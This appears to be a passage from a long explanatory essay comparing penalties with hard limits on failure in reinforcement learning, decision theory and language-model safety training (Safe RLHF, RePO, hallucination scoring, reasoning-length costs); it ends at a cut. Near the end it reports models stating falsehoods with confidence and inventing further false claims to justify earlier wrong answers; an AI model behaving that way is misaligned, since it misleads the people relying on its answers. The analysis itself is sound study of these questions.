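The designer still has to set a penalty for each relaxation of the limit. This penalty is itself a weight, so it depends on the units of the running costs. The advantage is that the designer also sets a starting limit and can see the limit that training reached.

People also have to define failure. Ray and colleagues discuss the criticism that constraints only move this problem from the reward to the constraint, since a designer could forget a hazard in either. They reply that a system could learn constraints from human judgements, as it can learn rewards. They also expect constraints to carry over between tasks more easily than rewards, because a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building.

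### Checking that the system meets its limit

After training, someone has to test the finished policy. If its true failure probability is δ, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − δ)^n. For δ = 5%, this falls below 5% at n = 59, so a tester who sees no failures in 59 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%. The same confidence for a limit of 1% requires 299 runs without a failure, and for a limit of 0.1% it requires 2,995.

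A good policy can easily fail this test. Route C, which loses only 1% of parcels, gets through 59 runs without a loss 55% of the time. The company could instead allow up to one failure in 93 runs, which gives the same confidence. Route C would then pass 76% of the time.

The best policy under a 5% limit does much worse. It fails exactly 5% of the time, so it has less than a 5% chance of passing either test. To have a reasonable chance of showing that its failure rate is at most 5%, the company has to train for a stricter limit. With a limit of 2%, the safety margin raises the expected cost per delivery by 3.33, from 15.56 to 18.89.

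If oscillation leads an engineer to test many saved policies and install the first that passes, that policy may have passed by luck. With 20 policies that each fail slightly more than 5% of the time, there is about a 63% chance that at least one completes 59 runs without a failure. The engineer should therefore test the chosen policy again on new runs, which also have to resemble real deliveries.

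Aviation has much stricter numerical targets. American and European guidance for large passenger aircraft limits the probability of a failure that could destroy the aircraft to about one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. A neural network has no separate parts with known failure rates, so engineers can't do this calculation for a learned policy. Aviation engineers don't do it for ordinary software either, and rely on strict rules for writing and testing the code.

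## Is a limit on failure a rational thing to want?

Engineers can train a system to respect a limit on the probability of failure and test whether it does, but some decision theorists and operations researchers doubt that anyone should want such a limit. They argue that a person who uses one to make decisions will choose inconsistently. The argument starts from four conditions, or axioms, for rational choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in the 1940s.

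### Four axioms for choosing between lotteries

The axioms concern preferences between lotteries, and each policy amounts to a lottery because it fixes how likely every run is. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if L is at least as good as M and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

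Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if they gave each outcome a number, its utility, and chose the lottery with the highest average utility. The weighted objective has this form. A successful run's utility is minus its cost, and a failed run's is minus the sum of its cost and D.

The axiom that matters most here is independence. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explains it with a coin that has landed but is still covered. You choose L or M before seeing the coin. If it shows tails, you get what you chose, and if it shows heads, you get N either way. Your choice matters only if the coin shows tails, so if you prefer L to M, you should pick L.

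A limit on failure violates this axiom. Suppose any lottery within the 5% limit ranks above any lottery outside it, and lotteries on the same side of the limit are ranked by cost. The delivery robot's route B fails 5% of the time and route A fails 10% of the time, so B ranks above A. Now suppose a biased coin sends the robot along route C with probability 60%, and the company chooses the route only in the remaining 40% of cases.

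| Otherwise | Failure probability | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 4.6% | 16 |
| Route B | 2.6% | 19.2 |

Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with A is now better. The safe trips on route C lower the overall probability of failure enough to allow risky trips on route A, although C has nothing to do with the choice between A and B.

The limit also violates continuity. Under it, B is better than C because it costs less, and C is better than A because A is outside the limit. But B's chance of failure is already the full 5%, so adding even a one-in-a-million chance of A puts the mixture outside the limit and makes it worse than C. No mixture of B and A is exactly as good as C.

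Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, show both breaches in a constrained MDP with four possible histories. Their continuity example contains an error, because the history they say breaks the constraint satisfies it according to their own table. The argument still works with one of the other histories.

The priority rule violates only the continuity axiom. It ranks a delivery that costs 20 above one that costs 500, and both above a failure. Any lottery between the delivery at 20 and a failure therefore ranks below the certain delivery at 500, however small the chance of failure. The rule still satisfies independence, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery changes both failure probabilities in the same way. As Bowling and colleagues note, Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to extend utility theory to utilities with several components.

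### What must hold for a goal to be a reward

Reinforcement learning rests on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the informal claim that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the system receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when this is true.

The four axioms give a utility for each complete history, but a reward has to depend only on the latest step. To get such a reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In the undiscounted case, the axiom is that if two histories each have a probability of one half, and one extra step must be added to the start of one of them, it should not matter which one gets it.

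A deadline violates this axiom. Suppose a parcel has to arrive within 20 minutes, and one trip takes 10 minutes while another takes 20. The extra step is a five-minute stop to charge the battery. This stop makes the parcel late before the long trip but not before the short one.

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the current step t, such that

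utility of (t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × utility of h

for every later history h, and the best lottery is always the one with the highest average utility. The discount may differ from step to step, so the theorem covers ordinary totals as well as discounted ones.

A designer can often fix a violation of the fifth axiom by recording more in the state. For example, a reward can depend on whether the parcel is late if the state includes a clock. Recording more doesn't fix a violation of independence. In the nine-day rota, a counter and a varying penalty could reproduce one good policy under a limit, but the limit still ranks the mixtures of A, B and C inconsistently.

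The theorem doesn't establish that the axioms are right. Bowling and colleagues say they neither affirm nor refute the reward hypothesis, and they mention that independence met with early scepticism. Someone who wants a limit can reject independence. Arguing against limits therefore requires examples in which rejecting independence leads to choices that person would regret.

### Forty-nine parcels for 10 units of cost

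Suppose the robot has to use the same route every time, and the company opens a covered walkway that costs 18.01 per trip and fails 0.1% of the time. Under the 5% limit, the robot still takes route B, which costs 18 and fails 5% of the time. Over 1,000 deliveries, the walkway would cost 10 more and save 49 parcels. The planner rejects the walkway, just as the Mars landing planner rejected a much safer target.

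The planner makes the opposite mistake when a route's failure rate is just above the limit. Suppose there is also a tunnel that costs 5 and fails 5.01% of the time. The planner rejects it and takes B, which costs 130,000 more over 10,000 deliveries and saves one parcel on average. No single value for a parcel makes it sensible both to spend 130,000 to save one here and to refuse to spend about 0.2 to save one in the earlier case.

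Letting the robot choose at random reduces the second problem, because it can take the tunnel on nearly every trip and a safer route on the rest. But it makes the first problem stranger. Without the tunnel, the lowest-cost policy within the limit takes route A on 49.5% of trips and the walkway on the others, at an average cost of 14.05. Before the walkway opened, the best random policy within the limit had an average cost of 15.56. The company has built a nearly perfect route but loses as many parcels as before, because the robot uses the extra safety to cross the loading yard more often.

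A designer can keep the limit and also add a penalty. If the robot uses one route every time, a penalty of only 1 is enough to make it prefer the walkway to B. If it can choose its route at random, the penalty has to exceed about 81 before it stops crossing the yard. The penalty doesn't help with the tunnel, which the limit still forbids however much it would save.

### Changing the plan halfway

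When the robot follows its best random draw between A and C, it picks A with probability 4/9, and its chance of failure is then 10%. A planner that checked the 5% limit again after the draw would reject A and redraw until it got C. The robot would then take C on every trip, at a cost of 20, although route B meets the limit at a cost of 18.

*Equilibrium Policy on Dividend and Capital Injection under Time-inconsistent Preferences* (2025) studies when a firm should pay out its profits. It calls a decision maker naive if they solve the problem again at every moment without noticing that their preferences are time-inconsistent. The alternative is to commit to the first plan and follow it even when it no longer looks best.

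Naive replanning can guarantee a loss. *Time-Consistency of Optimization Problems* (Osogami and Morimura, 2012) describes a traveller who can take a main road or a side road. Traffic is normal with probability 80% and busy otherwise, and the traveller learns which only after reaching the first junction on either road. The traveller can cross to the main road from the side road's junction.

| Route | Time in normal traffic | Time in busy traffic |
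|---|---|---|
| Main road | 60 min | 120 min |
| Side road | 70 min | 80 min (80%) or 160 min (20%) |
| Side road, then main road | 65 min | 125 min |

Osogami and Morimura limit a risk measure that gives long delays extra weight, but a limit on the probability of failure leads to the same result. Suppose a trip fails if it takes more than 150 minutes, and the probability of failure can be at most 5%. The fastest plan on average is to drive to the side road's junction, cross to the main road if traffic is normal, and stay on the side road if it is busy. This plan takes 71.2 minutes on average, compared with 72 for the main road, and fails 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

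But if the traveller finds busy traffic at the junction, the side road now has a 20% chance of failure. A traveller who applies the limit again and has to choose one road therefore crosses to the main road. The traveller also crosses in normal traffic, so the journey always takes exactly five minutes longer than taking the main road from the start. Osogami and Morimura consider it a minimal requirement of rationality that the best plan doesn't depend on when one solves the problem.

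Applying the limit again can also make a system less careful. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) gave an early example, which *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through. A system may spend an average of at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. It has a 50% chance of landing in a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states whatever it does. Otherwise, it can choose between a cautious option that earns 10 per step and a bold one that earns 20 but spends 10% of the time in bad states.

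At the start, the bold option gives an average of 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the system has to be cautious. But once it has avoided the bad region, the bold option's 10% is within the original limit, and a planner starting at that point would choose it. Haviv objected that the best plan from the start shouldn't depend on a region the system already knows it has avoided.

Chong and colleagues reply that the system should carry forward what remains of its allowance. In Haviv's example, the limit after avoiding the bad region becomes 5%, which only the cautious option can meet. For the delivery robot, the limit after drawing A is the number x that solves

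4/9 × x + 5/9 × 1% = 5%

so x is 10%, exactly A's failure probability. With this adjusted limit, the planner has no reason to draw again.

Chong and colleagues also show where the remedy leads to odd behaviour. In their example, someone wants to limit the average share of time they spend broke before retirement to 30%. Without a lottery win, a prudent life leads to 20%, which leaves ten percentage points to spare. If the chance of winning is 1%, carrying this slack forward gives the winner a limit of 1,020%, which no behaviour can break. The winner is therefore free to squander the money because winning was so unlikely that its consequences hardly affect the average, not because they have more money.

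Haviv recommended that each run respect the limit on its own. That stops the squandering, but it would leave no acceptable policy in his own example, since half of all runs go to the bad region. Chong and colleagues conclude that a limit should cover only what a decision can affect. In Haviv's example, this would exclude the bad region from the limit and allow the bold option, but the designer would no longer be limiting the system's total time in bad states.

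Another response is to require the limit in every state from which the system might continue. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) shows that this can leave a learning system without a stable policy. Suppose the limit is 5%, and a robot at a crossing can take a shortcut that fails 4% of the time or a slow path that never fails. If it doesn't fail, it finishes half the time and otherwise returns to the crossing. If the robot plans to take the slow path on later visits, taking the shortcut now carries a 4% risk, which is within the limit. But if it takes the shortcut on every visit, the total risk is 0.04/(1 − 0.96 × 0.5) = 7.7%. The robot then switches to the slow path, which brings the risk of taking the shortcut once back within the limit, so it switches back and the cycle repeats.

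Lee and colleagues prevent this oscillation with recursive constraints, and an approximate version of their method errs on the side of safety. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) instead keeps the plan and changes the criterion. It shows that if no other policy is uniformly better than a given one, one can construct risk measures for each later moment under which that policy remains optimal.

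Commitment is a reasonable answer for the delivery robot, since the 5% is an average over all the routes it might draw, not the risk of the one it draws. Commitment is harder for a robot that replans every second using new sensor data. Such a robot has to track its remaining allowance, and a programmer who passes the original limit to each new planning problem repeats the traveller's mistake.

### Paying to stay ignorant

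Free information can't harm a person who maximises expected utility, because that person can ignore it. Pozzi, Malings and Minca (2020) state this result for a person who acts without external constraints. Blau's *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974) gives an example from chance-constrained programming, a method in which some conditions have to hold only with a stated probability. In this example, information has a negative value, and perfect information is even worse than partial information.

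A simplified delivery problem shows how this can happen. Crossing the yard costs 10 and taking the road costs 20. On half the days the yard is quiet, and crossing it fails 2% of the time. On the other half it is busy, and crossing fails 8% of the time. The road fails 1% of the time on either kind of day. The limit is 5%, and the robot has to choose one route each day. A camera could show it, at no cost, whether the yard is busy.

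| | No camera | Camera, limit applies before the signal | Camera, limit applies after the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | yard | yard | yard |
| Busy day | yard | yard | road |
| Average cost | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Average failure probability | 5% | 5% | 1.5% |

Without the camera, the robot crosses the yard every day and just meets the limit. If the limit applies before the camera's signal, to the average risk over both kinds of day, the robot can ignore the camera and do no worse. If the limit applies after the signal, to each day's risk given what the robot knows, the robot may not cross a busy yard, and its average cost rises by 5. A planner that counts only cost would then accept up to 5 in extra cost per delivery to be without the camera.

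The camera can also help under the second rule. With a limit of 4%, a robot without a camera has to take the road every day, at a cost of 20. With the camera, it can cross the yard on quiet days, and its average cost falls to 15.

The problem disappears when a penalty replaces the limit. At D = 200, crossing the yard without the camera has a total of 20. With the camera, the robot crosses on quiet days for a total of 14 and takes the road on busy days for a total of 22. The average is 18, so the camera is worth 2.

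Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming, disputed Blau's conclusions in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. The argument continued for more than a decade. In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), Hogan, Morris and Thompson called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and found little evidence that people applied it with enough care. Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the critics' simple example contained an error.

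Jagannathan then tried to remove the anomaly by adding a utility function. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that this produced a different problem, so the absence of the anomaly there didn't refute Blau. Nau used a numerical example in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

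LaValle seems right that replacing a limit with a utility function removes the anomaly by removing the limit. But the camera's negative value is less alarming than it looks, because the extra 5 per delivery also reduces the failure probability by 3.5 percentage points. This counts as a loss only because the planner assigns no value to safety beyond the limit.

The practical danger of limiting the risk a company knows about is that it gives the company an incentive to save money by not installing cameras. Applying the limit before the signal arrives removes that incentive, but allows the company to send the robot into a yard it knows to be busy. Someone hurt there on a busy day would probably not accept the justification that the yard is quiet on other days.

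### A compromise within expected utility

Some of the attraction of a limit is that it puts a floor under the success probability. Freire and Delgado, in *GUBS* (2017), look for a similar floor without giving up expected utility. Their criterion, short for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics, gives each run the utility

U = u(C) + K × (1 if the run reaches the goal, otherwise 0)

Here C is the run's total cost, u is a bounded function that falls as the cost rises, and K is a bonus for success. If K is larger than the difference between the highest and lowest values of u, every successful run is better than every failed one.

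The bounds on u limit how much success the planner will give up to save cost. Suppose one policy succeeds with probability P and another with a lower probability P′. GUBS can prefer the second only if

P′/P > K / (u_max − u_min + K)

The best-studied version, eGUBS, uses u(C) = e^(λC) with a negative λ, so u lies between 0 and 1. A run that never reaches the goal counts as infinitely costly, so its utility is 0. With K = 19, the right-hand side is 19/20, so the chosen policy has at least 95% of the highest achievable success probability. In *GUBS criterion*, Crispino, Freire and Delgado (2023) develop this into arbitrary trade-offs between cost and success. A penalty D can't give this guarantee for all problems, because a large enough difference in cost outweighs any fixed penalty.

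Suppose that every successful trip by the delivery robot costs exactly the figure for its route, and that λ is −0.1.

| Option | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Route A | 2.131 | 3.031 |
| Route B | 2.057 | 3.007 |
| Route C | 2.114 | 3.104 |
| Not setting out | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes A at K = 2 and C at K = 3, switching at about K = 2.19. Its failure rate still jumps from 10% to 1%, as it did with a penalty, and it never takes B at any K above 1. The guarantee is also loose. At K = 2, the robot is guaranteed only two thirds of the best success probability but achieves about 91% of it.

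GUBS therefore removes part of the tuning problem. A designer can set K without knowing the costs, by choosing what share of the highest achievable probability of success a policy must keep. The other parameter, λ, still depends on the units of cost, and Freire and colleagues say that both parameters have to come from the user the system acts for. K also can't express an absolute limit. If the best policy succeeds 60% of the time, K = 19 allows one that succeeds 57% of the time, even if a regulator requires more.

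Because GUBS maximises an expected utility, it has no cliff, free information can't hurt it, and its plans stay optimal as a run proceeds. But the planner must track the cost so far, which violates the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues unless the state records that cost. At K = 2, the robot takes A if it starts fresh, but C if it has already incurred a cost of 30. Cost savings matter less as the total rises, and beyond a certain total the best policy maximises the probability of success and uses cost only to break ties. The robot at the jammed door did the reverse, taking risks only after many careful attempts.

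Freire and colleagues found that simpler policies can use much less memory with a small loss in performance. *Arbitrary trade-offs between cost and probability-to-goal and heuristic search algorithm* (Crispino, 2023) adds a search method that can be faster when the state space is very large or a good heuristic is available.

### Preferences and requirements

Defenders of limits can accept every example above and still deny that a limit is irrational, because a limit often doesn't describe anyone's preferences. An employee who may spend up to 1,000 without approval needs a manager's approval to buy a machine for 1,001, even if it would save 10,000. This doesn't mean that the employee values the last unit of money at 10,000, only that a manager decides on purchases above 1,000.

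A limit on failure can divide authority in the same way. Roche and colleagues want a minimum success probability because neither a strict priority for success nor a penalty lets a human operator control the trade-off directly. The planner may choose freely within the limit, which only the operator may change. This also suggests that the planner shouldn't use the tunnel that fails 5.01% of the time, but should report that a slightly looser limit would save 13 per delivery.

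Limits can also express duties to particular people. Suppose a company has two depots with equal numbers of deliveries, both under a 5% limit on failures. Reducing failures by one percentage point costs 1.11 per delivery at the first depot and 0.20 at the second. Changing the limits to 6% at the first and 4% at the second would lose the same number of parcels and save 0.91 for every pair of deliveries, one from each depot. Separate limits prevent trades like this, which a single penalty weight would make automatically.

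If one insurer pays for every lost parcel, the separate limits waste money. But if the company has promised each customer a 95% chance of delivery, it can't make up for breaking that promise to one customer by doing better for another. The penalty treats failures as interchangeable, but whether they are depends on who bears them. The objection from independence is strongest when the same person pays the running costs and suffers the failures.

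A third defence of limits, that nobody knows the right penalty for failure, is weaker than it sounds because a limit also implies a penalty. The implied penalty is the limit's multiplier, which is 111 per lost parcel for the delivery robot. A limit does let a designer act before choosing a penalty, and the planner can then report the implied penalty so that the designer can reconsider.

A designer may also deny that a correct penalty for failure exists. This rejects completeness, the first axiom. Bowling and colleagues point out that Aumann developed a version of the theory without it in 1962. Someone may be unable to say how many minutes of faster delivery would justify one more injured pedestrian, yet be sure that one injury in ten trips is too many. A limit records the judgement this person can make. But it also treats a 5% chance of failure and a 5.01% chance as different in kind, which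 few people believe, so the exact threshold needs its own justification, such as a contract, a law or a promise.

Most of the disagreement comes from using the same instruction to express either a preference or a requirement. A preference is a willingness to trade, which a weight expresses directly. A limit is appropriate for a requirement, which is a condition the system has no authority to trade away. Asking the company what saving per delivery would justify a failure rate of 6% instead of 5% distinguishes the two. If the company answers 2, it has stated a preference, and D should be 200. If it answers that the customers would have to agree first, it has stated a requirement.

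A requirement also needs a scope, because "at most 5%" could apply to the average over all deliveries, to each customer, or to each trip given what the robot's camera shows. A limit on the average allows the random draw between A and C, while a limit on each trip forbids crossing a busy yard. Haviv's and Blau's examples show that a planner can't choose between these readings for the designer, though neither example proves that one of them is irrational.

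## How does the choice appear in training language models?

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the model is a policy and each answer is a run. Developers have to choose between a penalty and a limit when they train a model to avoid giving harmful answers, guessing when it doesn't know, and reasoning longer than it needs to.

### Harmful answers

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If one score covers both helpfulness and safety, their relative weight depends on how each rater happened to balance the two.

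In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Raters ranked answers once for each and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model that scores harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below zero. They wanted every possible answer to have a cost of at most zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a Lagrange multiplier during training to enforce the limit.

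Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The multiplier was not the only cause, because the researchers also attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the successful attacks to the training prompts.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the cost. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred the results of the adaptive method. Another fixed weight might have matched the adaptive method, since the researchers tried none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5.

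### A safe average with unsafe answers

The cost in Safe RLHF is a score with no fixed range, so a limit on its average doesn't limit the share of harmful answers. Suppose 90% of prompts are everyday questions, whose answers each have a cost of −10, and the other 10% are about medicines, whose answers each have a cost of 20. The average is −7, well below a limit of zero, although every answer about medicines is harmful.

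*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". Its method, RePO, replaces every negative cost with zero, so a very safe answer can't make up for a harmful one. RePO multiplies the remaining costs by a weight that rises, up to a cap, as long as the model gives any harmful answers in training. Peng, Guo and colleagues compared it with Safe RLHF on two small models.

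| Model and method | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

All four models meet the limit on average cost, including the one that answers almost a quarter of the prompts unsafely according to the cost model. RePO does better but doesn't achieve its aim of making every answer safe. GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, so the last two columns aren't directly comparable, but its lower figures suggest that the cost model is lenient.

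*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the limit on average cost but replaces the adaptive weight with a fixed penalty weight on any excess over the limit, partly because the guarantees of Lagrangian methods don't cover the final policy. This may simplify training, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the average.

Training a finished model further on a new task can weaken its earlier safety training. To limit this, *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) measures how far the log-probability of each answer in a set of safe examples has fallen. It allows a fall of more than 0.1 for at most 5% of the answers, instead of limiting the average fall.

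Such a count is hard to use in training because it doesn't change until an example crosses the threshold. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore limit a substitute that is never smaller than the true share. With their settings, the substitute is ten times the average fall, counting improvements as zero. If 1% of the examples fall by 0.6 and the rest don't change, the true share is 1% but the substitute is 6%, so the method rejects a model that meets the stated limit. The substitute is conservative, like the sum of risks in the Mars landing. In tests where half of the new training data was harmful, the method outperformed existing defences on three models and three tasks.

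Another approach gives the worst answers more weight. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the whole distribution of a model's costs with the distribution before safety training. One version considers only the fraction of answers with the highest costs. The cost model classified 97% of this version's answers as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, although its average cost was higher and it was less helpful. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, a judge model rated it less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

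That version pools the answers to all prompts. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an objective that uses the worst fraction of answers to each prompt separately, so good answers to easy prompts can't hide bad answers to a difficult one.

### Testing before release

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check that a model also meets its limit on new prompts. The method sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the rest under a stricter limit than the stated one. It then uses the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost. If the bound exceeds the stated limit, the program returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

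Suppose the limit is zero, the average cost in the test is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 10. At 90% confidence, the upper bound on the average cost is about −0.3 with 4,000 test answers, so the model passes. With 100 answers the bound is about 0.8, and the same model fails because the evidence is too weak.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit, which is just enough to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 10%. The guarantee still applies to average cost, so it doesn't prevent safety compensation. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, which is unlikely once people look for prompts that get unsafe responses.

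### When the judge is wrong

*Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) limits a model that reads images and text to helping with at most 10% of harmful requests and refusing at most 10% of harmless ones. Another model, the scorer, estimates the probability that each answer makes one of these two errors.

Han's scorer ranked answers well but overestimated the refusal rate, putting it at 18% when the true rate was 2%. The training program compares the scorer's estimate with the limit, so if the estimate is too high by b, the weight on refusals settles only when the true rate equals the limit minus b. With a limit of 10%, that is 10% − 16% = −6%, which no model can reach. The weight therefore kept rising, which discouraged the model from refusing even harmful requests.

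Without limits, the model gave harmful answers to 8.9% of the test prompts. With both limits and the uncorrected scorer, the figure was 7.6%. Han then corrected the scorer with 200 labelled answers for each question it had to judge, and the figure fell to 4.8%. The model also refused 4% of harmless requests, up from 1.3% without limits.

The corrected limit wasn't met on every kind of prompt. On HADES, an unfamiliar set of attacks that hide harmful intent in images, the rate fell from 28.9% to 12.8%, still above 10%. In another test, Han set limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harmful answers and measured rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%. Each stricter limit lowered the rate, but the model still exceeded the 5% limit on the test prompts.

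Han also found that a common training method can cancel the weight. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several answers to the same prompt and compares their rewards. Each answer's reward is 1 − (1 + λ)p, where p is the estimated probability that the answer is harmful, so a larger weight λ increases the differences between rewards. But GRPO normally divides those differences by the spread of the rewards, which grows by the same factor, so the weight cancels. In this set-up, the weight rose above 3 without making the model any safer. A fixed penalty would cancel in the same way.

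Developers still use penalties to train widely deployed models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity. A limit on only the number of harmful answers would treat mild and severe ones alike. The reward also favours helpfulness, including partial answers that leave out the dangerous details. Compared with an earlier model, o3, GPT-5 was safer on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, its remaining failures were less severe, and it was much more helpful.

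### Wrong answers

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

They propose deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions. If an answer is right with probability p, the expected score for giving it is

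p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. The model should therefore answer exactly when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1, 75% to a penalty of 3, and 90% to a penalty of 9. (The paper gives 2 for 75%, but a penalty of 2 produces a threshold of two thirds.)

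When a language model answers a single question, a penalty and a limit are interchangeable, because the model's only alternative is to abstain, which is always worth zero. "Lose 3 points for an error" and "answer only if the chance of error is below 25%" lead to the same answers. The delivery robot's penalty could not be converted into a limit this way, because its switching points depended on the costs and risks of every route.

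If the score for abstaining changes, so does the threshold. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, but abstaining loses 1 point because a customer then has to wait for an expert. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model is more than 50% confident, instead of 75%.

The rule also requires calibrated confidence, meaning that the model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. With a 75% threshold, a model that is 90% confident but right only 70% of the time will answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, so training can damage the confidence estimates that the rule depends on.

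A threshold for each answer also differs from a limit on the overall error rate. Suppose a model is 95% confident on half of its questions and 60% confident on the rest. With a 75% threshold, it answers only the first half and gets 5% of those answers wrong. If it only has to keep errors below 25% of its answers, it can answer every question and get 22.5% wrong.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the penalty should ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the user. Stating a threshold avoids the need to agree on one number, since a well-calibrated model can follow any threshold it is given. Earlier research had often penalised errors without telling the model the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues mention an exception, the "risk-informing" prompts of Wu and colleagues, which state the penalty.

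### Why the threshold fails over long tasks

A model that is 95% confident at each of 20 steps passes a 90% confidence threshold every time. But if errors are independent, it gets the whole task right only 36% of the time. To have a 90% chance of finishing without an error, it would need to be right at each step about 99.5% of the time.

A language model's errors often aren't independent. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then made further false claims to justify it. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%, so many of the later errors came from staying consistent with the first one rather than from a lack of knowledge.

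Whether stopping is the better choice can also change during a task. Suppose a task has two steps, each with an 80% chance of success. A correct result scores 1, a wrong one −3, and stopping 0. Either step alone would be worth attempting, because its chance of success is above the 75% threshold. But both steps succeed only 64% of the time, so attempting the whole task scores 0.64 − 0.36 × 3 = −0.44 on average, and the system shouldn't start.

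If the system can test for any mistake after the first step without losing reward, and can stop without a penalty when it finds one, starting has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.8 − 0.2 × 3) = 0.16. This value would be positive even if the first step rarely succeeded. How confident the system must be before it acts depends on what it can check and undo later, so the designer has to solve an MDP instead of applying a threshold.

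### Length of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each token takes time and costs money. A developer can deduct a fixed amount α per token from the reward, or minimise the number of tokens subject to a required accuracy. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard, and the model can reason briefly or at length.

| Questions | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
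|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% right, 100 tokens | 96% right, 1,000 tokens |
| Hard | 30% right, 500 tokens | 75% right, 5,000 tokens |

If a right answer earns 1 point, long reasoning on a hard question gains 0.45 points for 4,500 extra tokens, or 0.0001 points per token. At α = 0.00009, the model reasons at length on the hard questions and gets 85% of all questions right. At α = 0.00011, it reasons briefly on everything and gets 62.5% right. No fixed α gives 80% accuracy. If 80% accuracy were required, the model would use long reasoning on seven of every nine hard questions, and its average answer would take 2,050 tokens, compared with 2,550 at 85% accuracy.

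*Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with the problem of maximising accuracy within a cost limit β. It then sets the multiplier by hand, so β no longer affects what the model learns.

GRPO makes the coefficient harder to choose. It encourages answers whose reward is above the group's average and discourages the rest, so a length penalty can cause it to discourage a long answer that is correct. *SmartThinker* (2026) derives the largest coefficient that avoids this:

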